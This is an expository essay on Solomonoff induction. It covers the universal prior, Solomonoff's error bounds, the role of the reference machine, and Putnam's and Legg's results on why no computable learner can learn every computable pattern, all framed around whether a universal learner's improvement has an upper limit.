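# Can a universal learner stop improving? The argument that learning has no upper limit, and what it assumes

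## The question, the terms and the argument

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of data continues. Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), an American pioneer of artificial intelligence, first described it in 1960. The method considers every pattern that a computer program could produce, gives more initial weight to patterns with shorter programs, and adjusts the weights as data come in. In principle, it finds any such pattern in the data. The question is whether the performance of a learner that can do this could ever level off for good. One argument holds that it could not, because a system able to discover every computable pattern has no highest level at which it must stop.

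A universal learner is unusual in machine learning, which ordinarily starts from the lesson that there is no "free lunch". Sterkenburg (*Solomonoff Induction*, 2026) explains that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, and that the assumptions that help it in some circumstances make it fail in others. Solomonoff's method appears to need only one mild restriction, that a computer program could have produced the pattern. Rathmanner and Hutter (*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, 2011) defend the method as a formal framework for inductive reasoning, which means reasoning from what someone has observed to what they have not. Sterkenburg doubts that it is a universal method.

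### Sequences, sources and loss

The setting is sequential prediction. A predictor receives symbols one at a time and, before each one, assigns a probability to every symbol that might come next. The symbols could be letters of a text, sensor readings or zeros and ones. In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, a 2010 conference paper, Solomonoff held that every problem of induction fits this form, which is why results about binary strings can be treated as results about learning in general.

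A *source* is whatever generates the data, and a predictor needs to know only the probabilities it gives to each next symbol. Two examples, both adapted from Solomonoff's *Algorithmic Probability* (2009), are enough for most of what follows. One source prints 010101… forever, so it always gives the correct next symbol a probability of 1. The other is a bent coin that lands heads 70% of the time, regardless of earlier flips.

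Something is *computable* if a computer program can produce it step by step. The alternating string is computable. The coin is too, because a source counts as computable if a program can state the probabilities of its results. No program can list the coin's results in advance, but a very short one can state their probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3. Statistical regularities therefore count as patterns, just as exact ones do.

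The standard score is *log loss*, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, measured in bits. Lower scores are better. The loss is zero if the predictor was certain of the right symbol, 1 bit if it gave that symbol a probability of one half, and infinite if it ruled the symbol out. Once a predictor has learned the pattern in 010101…, its loss is zero on every later symbol. On the bent coin, a predictor that knows the true odds loses about 0.51 bits on each head and 1.74 on each tail, an average of 0.88 bits a toss. No other fixed forecast does better. A forecast of 50% loses exactly 1 bit a toss, and an overconfident forecast of 90% heads loses about 1.10 on average.

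Those 0.88 bits are the coin's *noise floor*, the average loss that remains even for a predictor that knows the source exactly. For the sequence 010101…, the floor is zero. A camera pointed at the hand that tosses the coin might allow better forecasts, but then both the data and the source would be different.

### How the method weighs programs

The *description length* of a thing, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and often written K, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic information theory* gives the example of a string that can be described as "32 repetitions of '01'" and another of the same length that presumably has no description simpler than the string itself. The description length depends on the *reference machine*, the universal computer or programming language used for the programs. Any universal machine can simulate any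 other with a fixed translation program, so description lengths on two machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits. Solomonoff warned, however, that with small samples the choice of machine can change the results considerably.

The *universal prior* turns program lengths into starting weights. If the reference machine reads random coin flips as its program, a particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), so every extra bit halves a program's weight. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) write in *Algorithmic probability* that the prior's main drawback is that no program can compute it exactly, so anyone who uses it has to approximate.

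Solomonoff's method, the *universal predictor*, forecasts the next symbol by taking a weighted average of all the programs' forecasts. Each program's weight is 2^(−L) × S, where L is its length in bits and S is the probability it gave to all the data so far. The weight is large when L − log₂ S is small. Since −log₂ S is the program's total log loss, each extra bit of length or loss halves the weight.

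Suppose, using invented lengths, that the program "every symbol is a fair coin toss" takes 10 bits and "alternate 0 and 1" takes 15. The fair-coin program then starts with 32 times the weight of the alternating program. If the data are 010101…, each symbol halves the fair-coin program's S, while the alternating program's S stays at 1. The two weights are equal after five symbols, and after twenty the alternating program has more than 32,000 times the weight of the fair-coin program. A third program, "alternate for a thousand symbols, then print only zeros", fits those twenty symbols just as well. If it takes 25 bits, it has about a thousandth of the alternating program's weight. This difference comes only from the preference for short programs, because no evidence can separate the two until the thousand symbols have passed.

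Noisy sources take longer to learn. If a program for the bent coin is 10 bits longer than the one for the fair coin but uses 0.88 bits a toss instead of 1, it saves 0.12 bits a toss and needs about 84 tosses, on average, to make up the difference.

### The history of the idea

In 1956, Solomonoff circulated a report on a machine for inductive inference at the Dartmouth summer workshop, where artificial intelligence began as a research field. He introduced his method in a 1960 report and followed it with a long paper in two parts. His central proposal, given in the abstract of Solomonoff (1964), *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, is to base prior probabilities on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print a given sequence. He also acknowledges in the abstract that "few rigorous results are presented".

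Solomonoff's 1964 paper introduced description length as a means of defining the prior. Andrei Kolmogorov (1965) and Gregory Chaitin (1969) arrived at the same notion independently, and it is now called Kolmogorov complexity. Accounts differ slightly on how much Solomonoff had established. His obituary, *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, credits him with proving the invariance theorem, which states that changing the reference machine alters description lengths by at most a constant. Sterkenburg credits him with an indication of the theorem, and credits Leonid Levin, Kolmogorov's student, with making the prior rigorous in 1970 and 1971.

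Solomonoff proved the method's accuracy in 1978. The paper's abstract, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, states that if any computable source generates the data, the expected total of the predictor's squared errors stays below a fixed bound. Solomonoff called the property behind this result *completeness*, meaning that the method eventually finds any describable regularity in the data, and does so from a relatively small amount of data.

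### Three kinds of plateau

A plateau is a period in which performance stops rising or, equivalently, loss stops falling. Whether a universal learner can "level off for good" depends on the kind of plateau.

Performance may have reached the noise floor. A predictor with an average loss of 0.88 bits a toss on the bent coin can't improve on that average, because the data contain no further pattern to learn.

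A predictor can also stall permanently above the floor. Laplace's rule, a classical formula, forecasts only from how often each symbol has occurred, adding one to each count before taking the ratio. On 010101…, the counts of zeros and ones stay about equal, so the forecast settles at about 50% and the loss stays at about 1 bit per symbol forever, although the floor is zero. More data of the same sort will not help, because symbol counts cannot represent the alternating pattern.

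The remaining kind is a pause before a further gain. The binary digits of π look like fair coin tosses to anyone who only counts them, but a fairly short program generates them. Suppose this program is 200 bits longer than the fair-coin program. For the first 200 digits or so, the universal predictor loses about 1 bit per digit and doesn't visibly improve. Then the π program outweighs the coin program, and within a few digits the loss falls almost to zero.

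Up to that moment, the loss curve looks the same as it would for a fair coin. A real system may also plateau because it has to search for the right program, which may take far longer than getting enough data. Solomonoff stated explicitly that a searcher always knows the best models it has found so far, but never knows whether a little more time would turn up much better ones. We cannot tell from a flat curve alone which kind of plateau it is.

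### The argument

A *universal learner* here is any system meant to discover every computable pattern. It can be the universal predictor, an agent built on it, or an approximation to either. The argument that such a learner has no upper limit runs as follows.

1. Every regularity that is useful for prediction is computable.
2. A universal learner gives every computable regularity some weight from the start.
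3. Evidence raises the weight of the regularity that governs the data, at the expense of its rivals.
4. More search brings a workable approximation closer to the ideal learner.
5. So there is no fixed ceiling at which the learner's performance must stop.

Premise 1 is a claim about the world, and people who accept it usually do so because they accept a physical version of the Church–Turing thesis, the view that a computer program could reproduce anything nature does. Sterkenburg calls this view hard to evaluate and reports the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, is not subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians face. A defender can reply that if no program could express a regularity, no other computer-based learner could use it either. A defender who says this no longer claims that the learner finds everything, only that it does as well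 as any program could.

Premises 2 and 3 describe the weighting. Every program has a finite length L, so its weight, 2^(−L), is never zero, and no computable pattern is excluded at the start. The counting predictor stalls on 010101… because its hypotheses don't include alternation, but the universal predictor's do. As in the example with invented lengths, a program that keeps predicting better than its rivals will eventually outweigh them, however small its initial weight.

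Premise 4 moves the argument from an ideal to things that people can build. A real program has time to try only some of the candidate models, so Solomonoff proposed searching for a set of models with the largest possible total weight, and continuing while time remains. In the 2010 paper, he compared this with the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through many cities. Anyone can measure two routes and keep the shorter one, and people accept a good route without knowing how much longer it is than the shortest possible one. He added that the closer an approximation comes to the ideal, the more likely it is to share the ideal's good qualities.

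The 2009 chapter comes closest to stating the conclusion. Solomonoff wrote that because approximations approach the ideal, with enough time spent on the search "we will eventually get as little error in prediction as is possible". He thought no computable method could offer the same assurance. At the end of the chapter, he expected an AI system built on these lines to become an extremely powerful general problem solver, far beyond the incomplete systems of the time.

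The words "as is possible" allow for a noise floor, so on a narrow reading step 5 means only that the learner doesn't stall permanently above that floor. On a given source, its loss eventually falls below any level that a better predictor could beat. The wider reading, that there is no upper limit to what the system can achieve, is the one that would matter for forecasts of AI, but the sentence in the chapter is not enough to support it.

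### What the argument leaves unstated

Getting from small prediction errors to performance without a ceiling requires assuming that the two are equivalent, and that a guarantee about the total error is useful for judging how soon the learner improves. The reference machine also matters, because it determines how many bits the right program needs and therefore how much evidence the learner must see first.

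The argument also assumes that a guarantee proved for an ideal that no program can compute can carry over to a system someone can run. Solomonoff gives some reason for caution in a 1997 abstract in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, where he presents a series of increasingly powerful approximations as the solution for practical induction but notes that some of their properties are "quite different" from those of the ideal. Even where more search brings improvement, "enough" search has to fit within the available time and computing power.

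The argument also assumes that the source of the data will keep following one fixed description, however complicated, and will keep supplying data that bear on the question. If the outputs of two programs first differ at the 1,002nd symbol, a learner that only ever receives a thousand symbols will never see the evidence that distinguishes them.

The argument also moves from predicting to acting. The theorem covers a predictor whose forecasts do not affect the sequence it observes, whereas an agent's choices change what it observes next, sometimes irreversibly. The score that measures an agent's success may also have a maximum.

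Applying the argument to present-day AI also requires assuming that trained neural networks approximate the universal predictor closely enough to learn the same range of things, even though they adjust numerical parameters and do not enumerate programs. If a system runs into one of these limits, anyone who still expects it to keep improving must assume that it can remove the limit by rewriting itself or designing a successor.

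## What the universal predictor is proved to achieve

Solomonoff's theorem compares the universal predictor with an informed predictor, which forecasts with the source's own probabilities. The informed predictor's average loss is the noise floor. The theorem sets a fixed limit on how much more the universal predictor can lose in total than the informed predictor, however long the sequence runs.

### The mixture and the dominance inequality

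The proof deals with the probability of a whole sequence. A source μ gives a sequence x the probability μ(x), which is the product of the probabilities it gives to each symbol in turn. A fair coin, for instance, gives any particular run of ten tosses a probability of 1/1,024. The universal predictor's weighted average can be written as a *mixture*, ξ, of the probabilities that all computable sources ν give to x:

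ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

K(ν) is the description length of the source ν, and the weights add up to at most 1. The predicted probability of a 1 after x is ξ(x1)/ξ(x). Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, explains that weighting every program separately gives the same mixture up to a constant factor. Some programs stop printing, so the mixture's probabilities can add up to slightly less than 1, but the inequalities below still hold.

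No term in the sum is negative. Dropping every term except the true source's can therefore only make the sum smaller, which gives

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K) × μ(x),

where K is now the description length of the true source μ. This is the *dominance inequality*. It holds for every sequence of every length, and the guarantees below all rest on it.

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides turns the probabilities into total log losses, so the universal predictor's total loss is at most the informed predictor's plus K bits. With the invented lengths used earlier, the bent coin takes 20 bits to describe. Over a million tosses, the informed predictor loses about 881,000 bits on average, and the universal predictor loses at most 20 bits more than the informed predictor on any sequence of tosses.

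The same reasoning works when no program could describe the source. Sterkenburg proves that, on every sequence, a mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most minus the logarithm of that predictor's weight. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is a number that no program can compute. Laplace's rule can still learn to forecast the coin from counts of past heads and tails. Because the rule is a short program, the universal predictor's total loss exceeds the rule's by at most the length of that program. This supports the weaker version of premise 1, that the learner does as well as any program could.

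The proof doesn't use the preference for short programs either. It works with any positive weights, but the bound then depends on the weight of the true source instead of K. Sterkenburg concludes that the method's reliability comes from dominance, and that it is unclear what a preference for simplicity adds. Hutter defends the preference by the size of the bound, showing that any other weighting a short program can compute improves on K by at most a constant.

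### From log loss to squared error

Solomonoff stated his result in terms of the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. If the true probability of a 1 is p and the forecast is q, the expected extra log loss on that symbol is at least 2(p − q)²/ln 2 bits, by a standard inequality. For the bent coin, forecasting 50% instead of the true odds adds about 0.119 bits of expected log loss per toss, and the inequality gives a minimum of 0.115.

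The expected extra losses add up to at most K bits over all steps, so the expected squared errors add up to at most (K ln 2)/2, or about 0.35K. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, give a bound twice as large because they count the squared error on both symbols. If K is 1,000, the expected total is at most 347. A forecast that misses the true probability by 0.1 adds 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of forecasts that miss by 0.1 or more is at most about 34,700.

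The log-loss bound holds on every sequence, but the squared-error bound holds only on average over the sequences the source might produce. Large deviations from the average are rare. Hutter reports that a closely related total error has a less than 1% chance of exceeding its limit of K ln 2 by 10 or more.

*Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) describes an exception, in which a universal mixture's forecasts stay bad on one sequence even though that sequence passes every test a program could run for being typical of its source. Such exceptions have a combined probability of zero. The paper avoids them by forecasting with the single computable source that best explains the data so far.

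### A source with a description of 1,000 bits

A deterministic source always prints the same sequence, so no averaging is necessary. The informed predictor loses nothing, and the universal predictor therefore loses at most K bits over the entire infinite sequence.

Suppose K is 1,000 bits, the length of a 125-byte program. The predictor loses at least 1 bit whenever it gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times, however long it runs. It can give the true bit a probability of 90% or less at most about 6,600 times, and 99% or less at most about 69,000 times. The 1,000-bit limit applies to the total loss, so if a few bad predictions account for most of it, the predictor can lose little afterwards.

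No method could guarantee much better than this. For any string of 1,000 bits, a program slightly longer than that can print the string and then zeros forever. If the string is generated by fair coin tosses, every predictor loses at least 1,000 bits on it on average, because no forecast of a fair coin can have an average loss below 1 bit per toss. Chernov and colleagues explain that with binary data, a learner can learn only one bit about the source at each step.

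### Where the learner levels off

After n symbols, the universal predictor's extra loss averages at most K/n bits per symbol. This average approaches zero as n grows, so the predictor's loss on any one source levels off at the noise floor.

The same happens if we count wrong guesses. On the bent coin, the best strategy is to guess heads every time, which is wrong about 300,000 times in a million. A bound in Hutter's 2007 paper implies that guessing with the universal predictor leads to at most about 5,800 more mistakes in expectation. Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* proves that the average number of errors converges to that of the best informed predictor. On a deterministic source, the best informed predictor makes no errors, and *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that the universal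 predictor makes only finitely many.

The theorem implies that the universal predictor's loss cannot stay a fixed amount above the lowest achievable loss forever. On a deterministic source, its total loss is at most K bits, so it can lose 0.1 bits per symbol for at most 10 × K symbols. Laplace's rule has no such bound, because it loses about 1 bit per symbol on 010101… forever.

"No limit" can therefore only mean that the predictor's loss approaches the floor of every computable source. It doesn't improve further once it is there, and on 010101… it ends up with the same loss as a tiny program that alternates 0 and 1. K can be arbitrarily large, so no single bound on the number of errors holds for all sources. A learner that keeps meeting more complicated sources can keep learning, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will meet them.

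### When the errors fall

A bound on the total loss does not determine when the losses occur. For example, a source could run a second program in the background, print a zero for each step that program takes, and print ones forever if it halts. A program that counts to 10^100 and stops is short in almost any language, so a source of perhaps 150 bits could print 10^100 zeros before it prints any ones.

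Until the switch, the data are identical to those from a source that prints zeros forever, so the universal predictor becomes almost certain that the next digit will be zero. When the first 1 appears, the predictor loses many bits in a single step. Chernov and colleagues prove that it loses about K(l) bits or more if the switch comes after l zeros, where K(l) is the description length of l. In this example K(l) is at most slightly more than 150, because the source's program determines l. The total loss stays within the bound, but most of it comes after 10^100 nearly perfect predictions.

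A variant of this source prints fair coin tosses until the background program halts and only zeros afterwards. The loss stays at 1 bit per symbol while the program runs and falls almost to zero soon after it halts. This plateau can last far longer than K symbols, unlike the one on the digits of π.

Solomonoff drew a stronger conclusion from his bound than it supports. In the 2010 paper, he argued that the squared error must fall faster than 1/n because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit and the sum of the errors does not. A finite total does mean that the errors can't stay above 1/n forever, but it allows occasional large errors. Suppose the squared error is 1/k² at step 2^k and zero at every other step. These errors add up to about 1.64, yet at step 1,048,576, where k is 20, the error is 1/400, more than 2,600 times as large as 1/n. The bound does imply that the error is below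 1/n at all but a vanishing share of the steps, because the errors would add up to infinity if a fixed share of steps kept exceeding 1/n.

The universal predictor's errors are this uneven. Hutter shows that after n ones in a row, it gives a zero a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the length in bits of the shortest description of n. Most numbers near a million take about 20 bits or more to describe, so the probability is usually around one in a million or lower. But it jumps at step 2^20, which has a much shorter description, because "print ones until step n, then a zero" is a short program whenever n is easy to describe. Hutter calls such steps "magic numbers". In his example of daily sunrises, the predictor gives doomsday a higher probability on day 2^20 than on a comparable random day.

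The total error is therefore small, but the largest error still to come shrinks more slowly than any computable function, because there are always later steps whose numbers have short descriptions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also draws this contrast between fast and slow convergence. Even when the sequence is all ones, no program can take any chosen threshold and compute a step after which the probability the predictor gives to something other than a one stays below it.

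More precise statements are possible for simpler classes of sources. Chernov and colleagues note that when symbols are drawn independently from the same distribution, as with coin tosses, the typical error after n symbols is proportional to 1/√n. They add that because Solomonoff's method is universal, no useful statements of this kind can be made about particular steps.

Once the learner has seen some data x, the total loss it can expect from then on is at most about K(μ|x) + K(l) bits, where K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the source μ when given x, and l is the length of x. Suppose the source repeats one random-looking colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. The original bound permits a loss of about 6.3 million bits, the description length of the image. But after one showing, the learner has the image, and only a small constant number of errors remain.

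In general, the term K(l) can't be removed. In the zeros example, anyone who knows the switch comes now can describe the source in a few extra bits, so K(μ|x) is small. The predictor lacks this information and still loses about K(l) bits at the switch.

### How the reference machine sets K

All these bounds depend on K, which depends on the reference machine. A fixed translation program lets one universal machine run another's programs, so changing the machine shifts the bound on total log loss by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the source.

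K is a fixed number, but it can be enormous. Suppose a machine first reads a billion bits of input. If they match a certain key, it runs the rest as an ordinary program. Otherwise, it copies the rest to its output. The machine is universal because any program will run after the key. But random input almost never matches the key, so a predictor that uses this machine initially gives nearly all its weight to sequences of fair coin tosses. Given 010101…, it assigns a probability of about 50% to each of roughly the first billion symbols, losing 1 bit each time, and then finds the pattern within a few more. It satisfies Solomonoff's theorem, with a K of just over a billion. If the data run out after 100 million symbols, the predictor will have learned nothing, whatever the source was.

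For binary data from a deterministic source, the bound is uninformative for the first K symbols on any machine, because a predictor that always forecasts 50% loses only K bits on them. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* therefore presents the theorem as a justification for using the method on "long sequences of low complexity". Both "long" and "low" are relative to the chosen machine. Sterkenburg points out that a given sequence's description lengths on two machines can differ by any amount, and that for any two versions of the universal predictor, there are sequences on which their forecasts never come to agree. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that the constant can prevent any finite-time guarantee that holds on every machine.

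Nobody would choose the machine with the billion-bit key, and Hutter expects the constant to be reasonable for natural machines, by which he means something like 100, perhaps even 2^30, but not 2^500. However, 2^30 bits is about 134 megabytes, far more than the data in many learning problems. He acknowledges that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical translation program. His remedy is to put existing scientific knowledge in front of the new data and predict how the whole string continues. The learner then starts with a long sequence, so the choice among reasonable machines matters less.

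Solomonoff came to see the dependence on the machine as an advantage. He writes in the 2009 chapter that he had long considered it a serious flaw and had searched for an objective machine to replace the arbitrary choice. When he thought he had found one, he realised he had no use for it. He argued that prediction is impossible without prior information, and that choosing the machine is a way to supply it. If the machine's language has short names for the concepts that matter in a field, good models in that field have short programs, and the learner needs less data to find them. Any universal machine preserves completeness, so the learner can still discover patterns its designer did not expect. Solomonoff also proposed revising the machine after each solved problem to incorporate what the system had learned.

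Solomonoff illustrated the choice with two physicians, one who diagnoses strictly by the book and one who also draws on his own experience with patients. He said that as a lawyer he might prefer to defend the first physician's decisions in court, but as a patient he would choose the second.

This is a good argument for using prior knowledge when it is available. But it also means that fast learning is due in large part to the knowledge someone has built into the machine. The theorem applies equally whether the right program takes 50 bits or a billion on the chosen machine, and a designer who doesn't yet know the source can't be sure which is the case.

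## Why no computer program can learn every computable pattern

Solomonoff's theorem is about a predictor that no program can compute, and no better formula could fix this. In 1963, a year before Solomonoff's long paper appeared, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no program can learn every pattern that programs can produce.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticising the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who wanted a formal rule for calculating how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam held that no numerical "degree of confirmation" could adequately reconstruct inductive reasoning. In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg reduces the argument to two conditions on a universal method, which no method can meet together. The method must eventually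 detect every computable pattern, and a program must be able to carry it out.

Putnam modelled his proof on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but a shorter one is enough. Suppose a predictor is computable, meaning that it delivers each forecast after a finite amount of computation. A program can then build a sequence of 0s and 1s one symbol at a time. At each step, it runs the predictor on the sequence so far and adds the symbol to which the predictor gave the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The program needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is computable. Yet the predictor never gives the next symbol more than a 50% chance.

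We can apply this construction to Laplace's rule, which adds one to each symbol's count and forecasts from the results. With no data, the rule gives both symbols a probability of 1/2, so we write 0. It then gives 0 a probability of 2/3, so we write 1. The counts are now equal, so we write 0 again. The rule then gives 0 a probability of 3/5, so we write 1. Continuing this way produces 010101…, the sequence on which the rule stalled earlier. Over the first six symbols, the rule loses about 7.1 bits, while a forecast of 50% every time would lose 6.

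A predictor loses at least 1 bit on every symbol of its defeating sequence, so it gives the first n symbols a probability of at most 2^(−n). By the dominance inequality, the universal predictor gives the first n symbols of any computable sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K), however large n is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, use these two bounds to prove that the universal predictor is not computable. If it were, its defeating sequence would be computable too, and the bounds would contradict each other once n exceeded K.

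Solomonoff gave a construction of the same kind and measured the predictor's squared error. The predictor's forecast is wrong by at least 0.5 at each step, so its total squared error after n steps is at least n/4, whereas the universal predictor's expected total never exceeds a fixed bound. He added that similar constructions exist for noisy sources, with any chosen error between 0 and 0.5 at each step.

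Choosing guesses at random doesn't help either. Legg explains in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that another program can simulate a randomised predictor, estimate how likely the predictor is to guess each symbol, and write the less likely one. The predictor then does no better than a coin toss.

### Identification in the limit

A learner could also try to identify the program behind the data instead of predicting the next symbol. In 1967, E. Mark Gold published a standard for this task, called identification in the limit. The learner guesses after each new piece of data and succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on a correct one, even if it doesn't know that they have settled. Legg traces his own standard for prediction back to Gold's idea. Under Legg's standard, a predictor has learned a sequence once it stops making errors for good.

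A learner can identify every sequence in a class if another program can list programs that generate those sequences, and every program on the list keeps printing forever. The learner guesses the first program on the list that agrees with the data so far. Only finitely many programs come before the first correct one, and each of them eventually disagrees with the data, so the learner eventually settles on the correct one.

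No program can identify every computable sequence. Suppose a learning program could, and it has seen some finite string. That string might continue with zeros forever or with ones forever. Both continuations are computable, and no single guess is right for both, so at least one of them must eventually make the learner change its current guess. A second program can try longer and longer runs of zeros and of ones until it finds one that changes the guess, add that run to the string, and start again. This produces a computable sequence on which the learner's guesses never settle.

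### Programs that may never halt

No program can list every program that always delivers its next symbol. This rules out one way to build a universal learner, suggested by Gold's standard, which is to average the forecasts of all the programs on such a list. To see why the list is impossible, suppose a program could list all the programs that take a whole number, always halt and return a whole number. Define a new program that, given n, runs the nth program on the list with input n and adds 1 to the result. The new program always halts, but for every n its result on input n differs from the nth program's, so it is missing from the list. This is called a diagonal argument because, in a table with programs as rows and inputs as columns, the results that the new program changes lie on the diagonal.

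Crossing the faulty programs off a list of all programs doesn't work, because no program can tell in every case whether another will halt. Solomonoff gives the example of a program that halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until the result is 4 or less. When he wrote in 2009, nobody knew whether the program halts for every positive whole number.

Solomonoff and Levin kept the faulty programs in their list, including those that run forever without printing anything. This list of all programs is easy to produce because it only has to contain every string of bits. The "add 1" trick doesn't lead to a contradiction here, because if the nth program never halts on input n, the new program doesn't either.

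A computer can approximate the probability that the resulting prior gives to a string x. It runs all the programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and adds 2^(−L) to a running total whenever a program of L bits has printed x. The total never falls, and it approaches the correct value. A quantity that a program can approach from below in this way is *semi-computable*. The current total is always a lower bound, but the computer cannot work out how far it is below the correct value. The wider class of semi-computable sources contains a mixture that dominates every member of the class, whereas no computable source dominates all the other computable sources.

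But a forecast is a ratio of two such totals, and a ratio can move in either direction. Suppose the programs found so far that continue x with a 1 have a combined weight of 3, and those that continue it with a 0 have a combined weight of 1. The forecast for a 1 is then 75%. If the search finds another program that has a weight of 4 and continues x with a 0, the forecast falls to 37.5%, and later discoveries may raise it again. The forecast is only *limit-computable*, meaning that the estimates eventually settle on the right value, but there is no way to tell when they have. Leike and Hutter compare this to an "anytime" algorithm, which a user can stop at any time to get a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to the correct one if the algorithm has run for long enough, but the user does not know how long that is.

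Leike and Hutter also proved that the forecasts are not semi-computable, so no program can approach them from below, however it organises the search. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose a program could approach the forecasts from below. Once its estimate for a 1 rose above 50%, the true forecast would have to be above 50% too. A second program could then search for a number of ones after which the estimate for another 1 exceeds 50%, write that many ones, add a 0, and repeat this forever. Each search would succeed because the string so far, followed by endless ones, is a computable sequence, which the universal predictor must learn. The second program would therefore produce a computable sequence with infinitely many zeros, each of which the predictor had given a probability below 50%, and this contradicts Solomonoff's theorem.

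Other versions of the prior are no easier to compute. Programs that stop printing leave a small shortfall in the prior's probabilities, which Solomonoff corrected by rescaling them. Leike and Hutter show that the rescaled prior is limit-computable but no longer semi-computable. Another remedy is to remove every program that stops printing, but that requires knowing which programs will keep printing forever, which no finite run can confirm. For some reference machines, the resulting prior is not even limit-computable. Leike and Hutter consider an ideal useless if no program can approximate it, so they treat limit-computability as the minimum requirement.

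Widening the class again does not solve the problem. Sterkenburg considers looking for a universal predictor among all limit-computable predictors. Putnam's construction still works, except that it needs an oracle, an imaginary device that determines which programs halt. The same is true at every higher level of computability.

### Solomonoff's defence and the problem of deadlines

In the 2009 chapter, Solomonoff called incomputability "a desirable feature", since only an incomputable method can be complete. He described a search that gives each candidate model a time limit, such as 10 seconds, and sets aside the models that haven't finished. Raising the limit lets more models finish, and every model that ever finishes does so under some limit. The approximations therefore get arbitrarily close to the ideal, and a higher limit is always worth trying. By contrast, extra computing time cannot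 improve a forecast from Laplace's rule, which is a simple fraction.

He also compared the universal prior with the square root of 2. No fraction equals √2, but we can calculate fractions as close to it as we like and state how large the error can be. Approximations to the universal prior also converge, but nobody can compute a useful limit on their error. Solomonoff thought practical work rarely needs one. A statistician can estimate how well a model will predict new data by using cross-validation, which means fitting the model to part of the data and testing it on the rest.

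Sterkenburg objects that a predictor cannot wait forever. In every round, something has to decide when to stop improving the estimate and issue a forecast. If a program can make that decision, the search and the stopping rule together form a predictor that is computable and, like any other computable predictor, has a defeating sequence. This is true of simple rules, such as "search for 2^n steps after n symbols", and of adaptive ones, such as "stop when the estimate has moved by less than 1% over the last billion steps". If no program can make the decision, a computer cannot really carry out the method.

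I think both of them are right about the limits they have in mind.

Solomonoff's assurance is that, for fixed data, the forecast approaches the ideal one as search time grows. But a learner keeps receiving data and must make each forecast by a deadline, as in Sterkenburg's objection. Nothing guarantees that the search will keep up with the data, and on the defeating sequence it never does. Premise 4 of the argument, that more search brings an approximation closer to the ideal, therefore holds for a single forecast but not for a whole course of learning.

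Sterkenburg also doubts that "approximate the ideal" is useful advice. Any computable predictor, even Laplace's rule, counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's method under some choice of reference machine and search limits. The theory doesn't determine which approximations work better in the short term, and all of them lose the universality that made the ideal attractive.

He cites a related dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth. Critics object that Solomonoff's method is incomputable and that it depends on the reference machine. Defenders usually answer the first objection by pointing to computable approximations, and the second by saying that the forecasts of different versions almost certainly converge whenever the data come from a computable source. Neth argues that they cannot give both answers, because two approximations need not converge. For example, the forecasts of Laplace's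 rule and of a predictor that includes alternation among its hypotheses never converge on the sequence 010101….

Solomonoff could accept much of this, since he regarded the choice of reference machine as a way to build in prior knowledge. His practical advice to keep searching and compare models on the data still holds. But he would have to give up the guarantee that a system someone actually runs will find whatever pattern the data contain.

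### How complex a powerful learner must be

In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, observed that practical methods derived from universal theories had all fallen far short of those theories. He asked whether researchers had yet to find the right way to make the theories practical or had reached a fundamental limit. His 2006 paper had already given part of the answer. It allows a predictor unlimited time, memory and data, and requires only that it eventually stop making errors.

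A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless zeros, even if a billion random-looking bits come first. But Legg proves that a predictor that can learn every sequence with a description of up to n bits must itself have a description of at least about n bits. For any predictor, a program that contains a copy of it and flips its answers generates a sequence the predictor always gets wrong. This program is longer than the predictor by at most a fixed number of bits, so if the predictor were much shorter than n bits, that sequence would be among those it had to learn.

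Slightly more than n bits are also enough. Legg's construction stores the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. After k symbols of data, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until that many have each printed k + 1 symbols. Once k is large enough, only the programs that print forever get that far, so the predictor has found them all and can follow one that fits the data. For n = 1,000, the stored number has at most 1,001 binary digits. No single program can calculate this number for every n, because a short program could then learn everything up to any chosen complexity, which the theorem rules out.

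These results seem less discouraging when computing time is considered. Legg shows that one fixed, short program can learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute once n is large enough. After n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and uses the first one that matches the data to predict the next symbol. A similar program would work even if the limit were 2^(2^n) steps. The sequences that only complex predictors can learn therefore take too long to compute for any feasible process to generate them. The short program is also impractical to run, since after 100 symbols it would need about 6 × 10^60 steps for a single forecast.

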